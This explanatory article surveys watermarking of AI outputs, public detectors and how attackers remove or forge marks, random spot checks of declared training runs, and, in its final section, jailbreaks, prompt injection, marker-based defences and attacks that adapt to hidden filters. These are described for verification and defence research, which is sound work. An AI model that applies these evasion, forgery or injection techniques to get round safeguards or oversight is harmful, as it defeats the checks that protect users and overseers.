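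Pseudorandom codes can also prevent a repeating pattern in images. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) uses a new string from the code to choose the sign of each value in the starting noise. The detector estimates the starting noise from the finished picture and applies the secret checks. Averaging thousands of these images would not reveal a common pattern, because each one starts from a different string.

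## Watermarks that anyone can detect

Only the provider can check a text for a secret-key watermark, and everyone else has to trust its answer. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why this can be a problem. A patient who wonders whether a language model wrote their medical summary may not want to send it to an AI company. And if someone takes a provider to court over a harmful text, the provider shouldn't be the one to test it.

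A public watermark should let outsiders check a text without making it much easier for them to forge or remove the mark. Publishing the key doesn't work for the Gumbel method and others like it, because anyone can then use the key to mark texts as well as check them.

A provider can also use different keys for marking and checking, so that it can publish the checking key. It can keep its key secret and let the public submit content to its detector. Or it can keep both the key and the detector private, but prove to others that it ran a particular check honestly.

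### A signature inside the text

Digital signatures already use separate keys for signing and checking. Fairoze and colleagues hide a signature in the text itself:

1. The model writes 16 characters in the usual way.
2. The provider signs a hash of these characters, which gives a signature of 328 bits, and scrambles the bits so that they look random.
3. For each bit, the model writes another 16 characters. If their hash gives the wrong bit, the model discards them and tries again.

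Each block takes two tries on average. The whole signature needs 328 × 16 = 5,248 characters, or about 1,000 tokens. To check a text, anyone can hash the blocks, unscramble the bits and verify the signature with the public key. The model may be unable to produce the right bit where it has no choice of words, so the researchers also tested a version with 32 extra bits, which let the checker correct up to two errors.

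Editing the text easily breaks the mark. Each hash also covers the earlier blocks, so replacing one word scrambles all the later bits of that signature. A long text can carry several signatures, but the scheme guarantees detection only if about 10,500 consecutive characters survive unedited, which is twice the length of one signature and its opening.

The protection against forgery is also limited, because the signature covers only the 16-character opening. The proof applies only to forgeries that share no stretch of 16 characters with a genuine marked text. An attacker could ask the model for a text that begins "The company said", which is 16 characters, and extract the signature. They could then use any language model to write a different continuation whose blocks hash to the same bits. Signing a longer opening would force the attacker to keep more of the genuine text.

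### Published networks and registries

A design called UPV trains one neural network to place the mark and another to detect it, then publishes only the detector. People can check texts on their own computers, but there is no proof that the detector hides how the secret network works. Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025) note in *PVMark* that attackers can use the detector to train a network that removes the mark. If the mark depends on only a few preceding tokens, attackers can also reconstruct the secret network, much as they replaced the secret scrambling step in keyed image classifiers.

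*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a public mark survive editing by putting less information in the text. The provider signs a 32-bit identifier and publishes it in a registry. It then turns the identifier into 96 yes-or-no questions about whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. Each possible next token is assigned an answer to one of these questions, and the model favours tokens whose answers are correct. A checker takes the majority answer to each question and compares the results with the identifiers in the registry. This method tolerates a few wrong answers, whereas a signature embedded in the text would fail if a few of its bits were wrong.

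In a test on 30 texts of 2,000 tokens each, the detector recognised all 30 before editing and 29 after 10% of the tokens were randomly substituted. With texts of 500 tokens, it recognised 24 of 30 after 10% of the tokens were randomly deleted.

The registry stops an attacker from inventing a new identifier, but not from writing a text that votes for an existing one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this. They want votes that outsiders can check but not predict, though their prototype has only a placeholder for that part. This seems unlikely to work if a text and the public keys are enough to check a vote, because there are only 192 possible votes (96 questions with two answers each) and an attacker could try them all for each candidate token.

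Their false-alarm results are also hard to interpret. An unmarked text should agree with any identifier on about half the questions, and the detector requires agreement on only half, so it should accept many unmarked texts. Yet it rejected all 90 texts that it was supposed to reject, even when the researchers lowered the requirement to 30%. The actual test must differ from the published description.

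### Proving that a private check was honest

Duan and colleagues keep the key secret and use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider proves that running the detector on a particular text with its key gives a particular score. To make the proof practical, they rebuild the detector from simple steps. The proof shows that the provider correctly hashed the key and the context for each token, compared each hash with a fixed threshold, and added up the results.

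An outsider learns the score but not the key, so the proof doesn't help them forge marks. But the provider has to take part in every check, and can refuse. The proof is convincing only if the provider fixed its key in advance. Otherwise the provider could disown a text by running the check correctly with the wrong key.

The provider also sees the text, which is a problem for the patient with the medical summary. *VOW* (2026) describes a check that hides the text from the key holder but lets the person who submits the text verify the result.

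### Why robust and public are hard to combine

In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) looked for an image watermark that anyone can check, nobody can forge, and ordinary editing doesn't destroy. In their design, a neural network turns the image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stays nearly the same when someone crops or compresses the image. The provider signs the embedding rather than the exact pixels, because saving the image again changes the pixels. It then uses an ordinary watermark to hide the embedding and signature in the image. A checker extracts both, verifies the signature, and tests whether the signed embedding matches the image.

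This design provably works if its parts are secure. One requirement is that nobody can make a different image whose embedding matches the signed one. But anyone checking a watermark needs the network to compute embeddings, so attackers have it too and can adjust an image's pixels until its embedding matches.

One of the best networks tested could tell an edited copy of an image from an unrelated image 98.6% of the time. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, it was right only 5.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. In 2021, Apple put such a network on users' devices to recognise known images of child abuse, and people soon found ways to make unrelated images match.

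Robust public detection is difficult because the detector has to judge whether edited content is still essentially the same. For images, this currently takes a neural network, and making the detector public gives attackers full access to that network. Fairoze and colleagues don't rule out another approach, but they expect any public detector based on deep learning to face attacks that exploit this access.

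Similarity between texts can be defined without a neural network. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, count the positions at which two texts differ. They combine signatures with a hash that still shows whether two texts are close. In their public-key scheme, a text passes if it is close to something the model wrote, and no efficient attacker can make any other text pass. This shows that marks can in theory be both robust and public, but only for substitutions, because rephrasing changes too many positions.

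Even this guarantee doesn't stop someone from adding a "not" to watermarked medical advice. Lin and colleagues let the checker recover the model's original passage, so a reader can see what changed.

Milis and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no cryptographic design was yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once, so they studied what would happen if providers opened their existing detectors to the public.

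### What a public detector gives an attacker

Researchers have compared attackers with no detector, those with a detector that answers only yes or no, and those who can see a score for every token. With a yes-or-no detector, an attacker can try increasingly drastic rephrasings and stop at the first one it misses. With token scores, an attacker can find the words that contribute most to the watermark and replace them with low-scoring ones, or forge a watermark by choosing high-scoring words.

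The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the two-key version of the Gumbel method, with the range across all four watermarks tested in brackets:

| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 82% (70–95%) | 93% (81–99%) | 99.5% (99.5–100%) |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 7% (2–34%) | 8% (2–40%) | 98% (16–99%) |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.1% (0–0.4%) | 0.3% (0.3–1.1%) | 6% (6–79%) |
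| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.1% (0.1–0.2%) | 0.1% (0.1–0.5%) | 48% (1–56%) |

Access to a yes-or-no detector helps attackers only a little in removing watermarks, because rephrasing already removes most of them. It raises the success rate by 4 to 11 percentage points and lets attackers change the text slightly less. It gives them almost no help in forging watermarks. Publishing token scores, however, makes forgery practical and lets attackers remove most of these watermarks by changing one word in ten.

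Publishing a single score for the whole text is nearly as risky. An attacker can submit the text with and without a particular word and work out that word's score from the difference. This takes at least twice as many queries, so limiting them would help.

A yes-or-no detector needs a limit too. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, an attacker who submits 1,000 unmarked versions of a defamatory article has about a 63% chance of getting at least one flagged. The attacker could then publish that version as the provider's work.

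### Publishing half the key

The two-key version of the Gumbel method randomly picks one of two keys to choose each token. Milis and colleagues suggest publishing a detector for one key and keeping the other secret. An attacker who uses the public detector can detect and manipulate only half the mark.

The provider first combines a text's scores from both keys to decide whether the text has a mark, then compares the two scores. In an untouched text, each token is equally likely to score higher on either key, so the totals should be similar. If the text seems unmarked but its public score is suspiciously low, somebody has probably removed the mark. If it seems marked but its public score is suspiciously high, somebody has probably forged the mark.

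For example, suppose the public scores of four tokens exceed their private scores by 2, 1, 3 and 1, a total of 7. Without tampering, each difference could just as easily have been negative. One of the sixteen combinations of signs gives a total of at least 7, so this would happen by chance one time in sixteen. Real texts have hundreds of tokens, which makes too many combinations to check, so the provider tries 50,000 at random and reports tampering if about one in a thousand or fewer gives a total at least as large as the actual one.

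The next table shows how this worked against attackers who could see token scores for the public key:

| Attack | Fools the public detector | Fools the combined score | Escapes both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, 10% of words | 99.8% | 79% | 32% |
| Removal, 20% of words | 99.9% | 99% | 3% |
| Forgery, 10% of words | 56% | 23% | 18% |
| Forgery, 20% of words | 99% | 85% | 19% |
| Forgery, 40% of words | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0% |

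Changing more words makes the public score more extreme and the tampering easier to detect. An attacker who changes 20% of the words would do better to ignore the detector and replace words at random, which removes the mark about 26% of the time.

These attackers didn't know about the tampering test. An attacker who does can shift the public score just enough to change the combined verdict. With this approach, forgery limited to 20% of words succeeded 45% of the time, up from 19%. Removal succeeded 31% of the time, up from 3%, which was slightly better than random replacement and did about half as much damage to the text. Attackers who shifted the score much too far were caught again, and their removal attempts succeeded less than 1% of the time.

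Such attacks need scores, and a public detector that outputs only yes or no may even lead an attacker to stop too soon. When attackers replaced up to 20% of the words and stopped as soon as the public detector output no, they evaded it 73% of the time but evaded the combined score only 5% of the time. Those who kept editing did better, but not as well as those who used all their edits without consulting a detector.

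Splitting the key also weakens the public detector. It missed 9% of full-length marked texts, while the combined score missed 1.7%. Given only the first 100 tokens, it detected 25% of marked texts, compared with 58% for the combined score.

The split also brings back the conflict of interest. If a forged text fools the public detector, only the provider can show that somebody tampered with it, and a court would have to trust the provider's word. A zero-knowledge proof of the tampering test's result might solve this, as long as the provider had fixed both keys beforehand. The private key must also stay secret indefinitely, because if it leaked, attackers could adjust both scores together and the tampering test would no longer work.

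### Detectors open to the public

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in early October 2026. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported the opening on 7 October, while Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, dates it to 6 October. Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can upload an image, video or audio file and check it for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The portal doesn't check text.

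For images, Google's detector reports only whether it found a mark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments have one, which gives an attacker more information. Google sets daily limits, bans bulk checking by software, and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. These measures make it harder to try thousands of altered copies. Milis and colleagues tested only text, so their figures don't measure how much a public image detector helps an attacker.

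The portal can't show that a person made a file. As Rijo notes, a file without a detectable mark may come from another company's model, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark.

Anthropic still restricts its text detector to a private preview for selected organizations. These include some business customers, which can use it to check their own Claude outputs if the EU AI Act requires it. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

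### Signed metadata

Anthropic offers everyone a free checker for images and other files that Claude has generated or processed, because these carry a different kind of mark. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record containing the file's origin and a hash of its contents. Anyone can verify the signature, and changing a single bit of the contents breaks the match with the hash. Forging a record for a new image would require the signing key or a way to break the signature scheme, so publishing the checker doesn't usefully help an attacker.

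The record is easy to remove, however. Anthropic warns that taking a screenshot, re-saving the file or converting it to another format can strip it. People often do these things without meaning to hide anything, so a missing record is very weak evidence about where an image came from. Plain text has nowhere to attach such a record.

Fairoze and colleagues show that a provider can instead hide the signature in the image by changing each colour value by at most one level. Software then can't remove the signature by dropping a separate record, but ordinary compression would still destroy it. The C2PA group has also considered using a watermark, or a hash that stays the same for similar images, to recover a record that someone has stripped. Such a hash has to recognise edited copies, so if it is public, attackers can look for unrelated images that match, as they did with Apple's hash.

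## Random challenges drawn after a commitment

An attacker with a public watermark detector can keep adjusting an image until the detector returns the result they want. An examiner can prevent this kind of cheating by making the other party fix its data before anyone knows what the test will be. The published value that fixes the data is a *commitment*, and the random question that follows is a *challenge*.

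Suppose a charity lists 10,000 payments and has invented 100 of them. An auditor can recognise an invented payment by asking the bank, but has time for only 300 enquiries. They proceed in this order:

1. The charity publishes a commitment to the whole list.
2. Someone draws 300 payments at random, in public.
3. The charity reveals those payments. The auditor checks that they match the commitment, then asks the bank about each one.

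A single hash of the whole list would be a valid commitment, but the charity would have to reveal all 10,000 payments before anyone could check it. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The charity hashes each payment with its own random salt, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one value is left. It publishes that value, the *root*. To open one payment, it reveals the payment, the salt and the 14 neighbouring hashes on the way to the root, and the auditor repeats the calculation. The charity can't swap in a different payment unless it finds two inputs with the same hash. (A commitment can also be useful without a challenge, as when Anthropic publishes hashes of software flaws it has not yet disclosed.)

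### The chance of escaping

If a fraction f of the records is false, a random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. The probability that k independent checks all miss them is

(1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, the charity escapes detection with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the auditor catches it with probability 95%. Drawing the 300 payments without repeats lowers the charity's chance of escaping to 4.7%.

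The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection is roughly 3/f:

| Share of false records | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The length of the list hardly matters, so 299 checks are enough for ten thousand payments or ten billion. But random checks are poor at finding rare falsehoods. If one payment among 10,000 is invented, 300 checks miss it 97% of the time.

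If the charity learns beforehand which 300 payments the auditor will draw, it can put its 100 invented payments among the other 9,700, and the auditor will never catch it. Nothing looks wrong, because the auditor makes the same number of enquiries and the draw is just as random as before. If the charity learns only half the draws, it can avoid those, and the other 150 checks miss all the invented payments about 22% of the time.

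The draw therefore has to stay secret only until the charity commits. Afterwards, publishing it does no harm and lets outsiders confirm that the auditor didn't choose the payments as a favour. This is a public-distribution guarantee, so the auditor needs a fresh draw for each list.

### Proofs with hidden coins

Computer scientists study such exchanges as *interactive proofs*. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a claim is true. The verifier should usually accept a true claim and usually reject a false one, whatever the prover does. Svensson (2018), in *Computational Complexity*, notes that interaction adds no power unless the verifier uses randomness, because the prover could otherwise work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation.

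With *public coins*, the verifier shows the prover each random value after drawing it. With *private coins*, the verifier keeps the values hidden and sends only questions computed from them. Some proofs seem to depend on hiding them, and the best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one gives the other. It's easy to prove that two graphs are isomorphic by showing the renumbering. Proving that they are not is harder, because 30 points already allow about 10^32 renumberings. *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) reports that nobody had known an efficient proof before this interactive one:

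1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin.
2. The verifier renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell which one was renumbered. If they are isomorphic, the renumbered graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover is right only half the time and passes 20 rounds with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. The same test works for someone who claims that two colas taste different. The coin flip must stay hidden from the prover, who could otherwise pass every round with a false claim.

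### Why public coins are enough

Graph non-isomorphism also has a proof with public coins, which Svensson explains by turning the claim into one about the size of a set. Suppose each graph has six points and no symmetries, so renumbering its points gives 6! = 720 different versions. The set contains every version of either graph. It has 720 members if the graphs are isomorphic, because both graphs then have the same versions, and 1,440 if they are not. The prover therefore only has to convince the verifier that the set is the larger size.

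A factor of two is small, so the verifier considers ordered lists of four graphs from the set. There are K = 1,440^4 such lists if the graphs differ and K/16 if they don't. The verifier draws a random hash function that assigns every possible list to one of K/4 slots, draws a random slot, and announces both. The prover must produce a list that falls in that slot, along with renumberings that prove its four graphs belong to the set.

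If the graphs differ, each slot contains four lists on average, and the chosen slot is empty only about 2% of the time. If they are isomorphic, the lists fill at most a quarter of the slots, so the prover succeeds at most 25% of the time. The verifier can repeat the test to separate the two cases as clearly as it needs to. The prover sees all the randomness before answering but can't change which lists exist, because the two graphs have already determined them.

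*Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) proved that any interactive proof with k rounds and private coins can be replaced by one with public coins and at most k + 2 rounds. If the claim is true, most of the verifier's possible coin sequences would lead it to accept, and if the claim is false, few would. So the prover shows that the set of accepting sequences is large, instead of answering a question based on one hidden sequence. *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* (Goldreich and Leshkowitz, 2016) concludes that random questions that "hide nothing" are enough, so the verifier doesn't need clever questions with hidden secrets.

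However, Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion increases an honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor, as Arnon and Rothblum (2021) note in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*. They also show that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, no general conversion that treats the original prover and verifier as black boxes can avoid such an increase. Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem makes hidden coins unnecessary in principle, but a prover with limited computing power may still depend on them.

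### Dice, beacons and blocks

A public draw has to be unpredictable when the prover commits, and nobody should be able to influence it. Colorado audits its elections by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' records of them. After counties submit their records, officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to get a 20-digit seed, and a public pseudorandom generator turns the seed into a list of ballots to check.

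Someone could bias the roll by using loaded dice or by declaring an unwelcome roll invalid and rolling again. One fair die is not enough to prevent cheating, because a cheat who controls the other 19 digits leaves only ten possible seeds. In the charity's case, ten samples of 300 cover at most 3,000 payments, which leaves at least 7,000 that no draw would check. Even 150 possible seeds would leave about 100 such payments, enough to hide all the invented ones. Twenty fair dice give 10^20 possible seeds, or about 66 bits of entropy, which is far too many to plan around.

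A *randomness beacon* publishes random values on a schedule, so people can get a shared random value without meeting to generate one. NIST's beacon issues a signed 512-bit value every minute, linked to earlier values by hashes. The links make it hard to change an old value unnoticed, but NIST, or someone who had broken into its system, could still learn a value early or choose it. Some users may hesitate to rely on NIST alone, since it published Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator widely suspected of containing an NSA backdoor.

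Another beacon, drand, divides this trust among several organisations, including Cloudflare. Each holds a share of a signing key. Together they sign the number of the current round, and the hash of the signature is the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the members can't choose the value. But if enough of them colluded, they could compute every future value in advance. So could anyone who derived the key from public information, which the elliptic-curve cryptography behind drand's signatures is meant to prevent.

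In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) suggest using the hash of the next block on a public ledger. Whoever produces the block sees the hash first and may be able to discard the block if the draw is unfavourable, though this usually means losing a reward. With one extra draw, the charity's chance of escaping would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%.

Hashing several sources together protects against one dishonest source, unless that source contributes last and can choose its value after seeing the others. To prevent this, the sources can first publish commitments to their values and then reveal them. A dishonest source can still refuse to reveal its value if the result would be unfavorable, which gives it another draw if the others start again.

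### Replacing the draw with a hash

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced the *Fiat–Shamir method*, in which the prover hashes the commitment and uses the result as the challenge instead of a random draw. A good hash function gives an output that looks random, and the prover can't know it before choosing the commitment. The prover can publish the commitment and the answers together, and anyone can check them later without contacting the prover. The method works only for proofs with public coins, because the prover computes the challenge.

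The prover can also retry in private. If the hash selects some of the charity's invented payments, the charity can change one salt, recompute the root, and get a new selection of 300 payments to reveal. It needs about 20 tries on average, which takes a computer less than a second, and the auditor sees only the successful try.

If each try succeeds with probability ε, the chance that at least one of T tries succeeds is at most Tε, and close to it while Tε is small. To keep the total chance to at most 2^−40 against someone who can make 2^80 tries, ε should be at most 2^−120. With 1% of the records false, that takes about 8,300 checks instead of 300. Practical proof systems need fewer checks because they encode the data so that any false claim corrupts a large share of it. If it corrupts half, 120 checks are enough.

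The hash must also cover everything the prover has to fix before seeing the challenge. If the charity's software hashed only the first 9,000 payments, the charity could see the challenge and then fake any of the last 1,000 that weren't selected for checking. Researchers have found omissions like this in real proof systems, which made it possible to forge proofs of false statements.

### A program that computes its own challenge

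The method can fail even when the hash covers everything. Security proofs usually treat the hash function as a table of truly random values, but a real hash function is a short program that anyone can run. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov exploited this difference to attack a practical proof system based on a protocol called GKR. To prove that a program gives a certain output, the prover commits to the program's private input, and the verifier then checks the calculation at random points.

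In a simplified version, the difference between the claimed and the correct calculation is a polynomial D(x), and the verifier accepts if D(r) = 0 at a random point r. If the claim is false, D might be x − 7, which is zero only at 7, and a verifier choosing among 2^128 points would almost never pick 7. But a cheating prover can design a program that runs the hash function as one of its own steps. The program computes r from the commitment and sets D to x − r, which is zero at the point the verifier checks, so the false claim is accepted on the first try.

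Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to do this for any hash function. They could also take any program and build another that always gives the same outputs, but for which they could prove a false output. Earlier failures of this kind involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail, whereas people were using this one. The attacker has to choose how the program is written, so they can't use the attack to forge proofs about every program.

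One repair is to use a hash that takes more steps to compute than the system allows in a program. GKR is practical only for programs with a limited number of sequential steps. Polyhedra, which makes the GKR-based system Expander, changed its software to hash the commitment many times in a row, so that a program within the limit can't compute the challenge. Arnon and Eylon Yogev later proposed a more general repair that adds a computational puzzle to the Fiat–Shamir method. They proved that it stops this type of attack in an idealised model, but the proof doesn't rule out other attacks on real hash functions. A draw from dice or a sound beacon avoids the problem, because no program can compute the draw when the prover commits.

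### Replaying parts of a training run

Spot checks could also show whether a company trained an AI model as it declared. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a long series of small steps. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes replaying randomly chosen segments. The developer records the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, and gives the inspector hashes of these records. The inspector later picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the steps between them starting from the first, and compares the result with the second.

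The inspector also has to know that the declared run is the one that took place. Shavit suggests that chips save a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments. A fixed schedule would let the owner swap in fake weights just before the chip saves each hash. If a chip in constant use saves a hash every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month.

Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. Shavit estimated that enforcing a worldwide limit of about 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. This assumes 10 million chips and a 90% chance of detecting any run at least twice the limit within 30 days of its end. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, enforcement would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

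Nguyen and colleagues tested the replay step on small networks with up to 500,000 parameters. Their cheating developer trained for only part of the run, then committed the last genuine checkpoint again and again. The developer also copied earlier training statistics with some noise added. Statistical detectors could barely distinguish these reports from honest ones, so detection depended on replaying ten segments of 50 steps each. The last column gives the range across three types of network:

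| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, (1 − f)^10 | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% was mostly due to chance. In 21 of the 22 runs that passed, none of the ten draws hit a fabricated segment.

The experiment drew the segments at the start of each run, which made no difference because the simulated cheats ignored the draws, though a real cheat might use them. To save storage, Nguyen and colleagues' design has the developer commit after each *epoch*, or pass through the training data, learn which of its segments the verifier will check, and delete the rest. But after the tenth draw, the developer knows that the verifier will check no more segments and can safely fabricate the rest of the run. The researchers suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the developer can't use earlier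 draws to predict later ones.

Spot checks are also weak against tampering with a single segment, perhaps to plant hidden behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of detecting this at 1.5–12% for their runs. A developer might also present segments of different runs as one run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a "glue-ing" attack. *OVIG* (2026) prevents gaps between segments by committing to a single sequence of states, in which each segment starts exactly where the previous one ended. The sequence must also begin with the declared starting weights and end with the delivered model.

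### What the checks cost

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The whole verification still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained a reference model, partly to find out how closely an honest replay should match. Committing one epoch at a time reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

Shavit notes that each checkpoint of a large model may need terabytes of storage. Developers also won't want to show inspectors their data and weights, so he proposes replaying segments of training on a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. He thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%.

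### When an honest replay doesn't match

An honest replay may not give exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add many numbers at once, and not always in the same order. These differences accumulate from step to step, so the verifier has to replay short segments and allow some error.

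Nguyen and colleagues calculate a segment's error by dividing the distance between the replayed and committed final weights by the distance the weights moved during the replay. A perfect match has an error of 0, and a fabricated segment in which the committed weights never move has an error of 1. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest replays, with a small minimum. For one type of network, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run. A high tolerance can let cheating pass. In one segment, the developer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

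If a false segment fails its replay only with probability q, the chance of escaping k checks rises from (1 − f)^k to

(1 − fq)^k.

If 10% of segments are false and replay always exposes a false segment, 29 random checks leave a 5% chance of detecting none. If replay exposes only half of the false segments, the chance is 23%.

Outputs of AI systems can vary even more than weights, for example when a language model picks its words at random. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) points out that a single replay can make an honest result look false or a false one look honest. It proposes replaying the run several times and comparing the median difference with a threshold. If the original run used an outside random value, the verifier reuses the recorded value, which makes the replay repeatable but can't prove that the value was genuine.

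A more serious problem is that a cheat may be able to construct false checkpoints that pass a replay. Shavit notes that researchers had already done this against an earlier method, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test such forgeries. The formula gives the chance of drawing a false segment, which is the chance of catching the cheat only if false segments fail the replay.

Shavit suggests making forgery harder by having developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know what weights will result. They would also have to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public pseudorandom generator, so that they couldn't pass off a partly trained model as a fresh start. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret, because developers have to commit without knowing them. Those tests would stay secret, unlike the random draws.

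## Protecting language models from hostile inputs

An inspector can make a developer commit to its records before the inspector draws a challenge. A chatbot, however, has to respond to every message it receives, so attackers can learn from each reply and try again.

Hostile inputs come in two main kinds. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads on the user's behalf. Hines, Lopez and colleagues point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that a request to transfer fifty dollars can be harmless when the user makes it and an attack when it appears in an email.

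Injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions (the *system prompt*), the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey.

### Random markers around untrusted text

Hines and colleagues developed *spotlighting* to help a model distinguish its instructions from the documents it reads. In the simplest version, the system puts one symbol before the document and another after it, and tells the model to ignore any instructions in between. An attacker who knows the closing symbol could insert it to make the document seem to end early. The researchers therefore advise developers to assume that the whole system prompt has leaked, and to draw a new random marker for each request. If the marker has five characters from a set of 30, a guess has about a 1 in 24 million chance of being right.

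*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) uses much longer markers. For each request, the system draws a random 128-bit value, hashes it with the time and a session number, and puts 96 bits of the result in the marker, which is too many for an attacker to guess. The marker has to stay secret only until the attacker has written the document, so a later leak doesn't help the attacker.

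But an attack can succeed without a forged marker. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, separate the two possibilities. Suppose the system picks one of n markers at random, a correct guess always succeeds, and the model obeys the hostile text with probability p even after a wrong guess. The attack then succeeds with probability

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × p.

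| Possible markers | If p is 5% | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 2^96 | 5% | 1% |

Beyond about a thousand markers, extra secrecy adds little protection, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the model following instructions that are plainly inside the markers.

In Dorzhiev and Liu's tests on Llama 3.3, one injection succeeded 88% of the time when the system chose its markers from a fixed list of 84, and 38% of the time when it used fresh ones. Secrecy may explain little of this improvement, since the injection was a fixed text that doesn't appear to have included any marker. The fresh markers also looked different from the listed ones, which may have mattered because Wang and colleagues had found that long markers with labels such as "BEGIN" work much better than short symbols or emoji. On a second model, the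 success rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which could be chance.

Hines and colleagues' most effective version rewrote the document in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, so it used no secret. It told the model to decode the document but not obey it. With GPT-3.5, this reduced the success rate of injections to 0% when the model summarised documents and 1.8% when it answered questions about them. Putting a marker between all the words reduced the rate in the summarising task from about half to 3.1%. However, GPT-3.5 was much worse at ordinary tasks when the text was encoded. The test attacks were also simple, since each told the model only to reply with a particular keyword.

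Google tried a similar defence that inserted markers into emails every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the defence worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the hostile instructions, which made the model less likely to act on them. That effect doesn't depend on a secret either.

### Hidden phrases and undisclosed filters

Another defence tests a document before the main model reads it. *DataSentinel* (2025) draws a random string of seven characters and asks a separate model to repeat it while ignoring the document that follows. If the string is missing from the answer, the model has probably followed instructions in the document, so the system rejects the document.

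Seven random capital letters have about 33 bits of entropy, but the attacker doesn't need to guess them, because the model sees them in the same prompt as the hostile text. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks designed with this in mind reduced detection to as little as 1.5%. Some of the moving memory layouts had a similar problem, because an attacker could get the program to look up a secret address for them.

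Developers can also keep the safeguard itself secret, for example by not disclosing what a filter looks for or the score at which it blocks a request. Results from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest how much this can help. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, they tested four safeguards for Llama 3 on 50 harmful requests. The protected model refused 98–100% of the requests when the attacker prepared the attacks on the unprotected model, but none when the attacker could use the complete system to prepare them.

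Most real attackers can't inspect the safeguard, but they can see when it refuses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that an attacker who revises each attempt after reading the reply can learn where a defence fails. A threshold with 1,000 possible settings has only about 10 bits of entropy, and each answer or refusal can reveal up to one bit.

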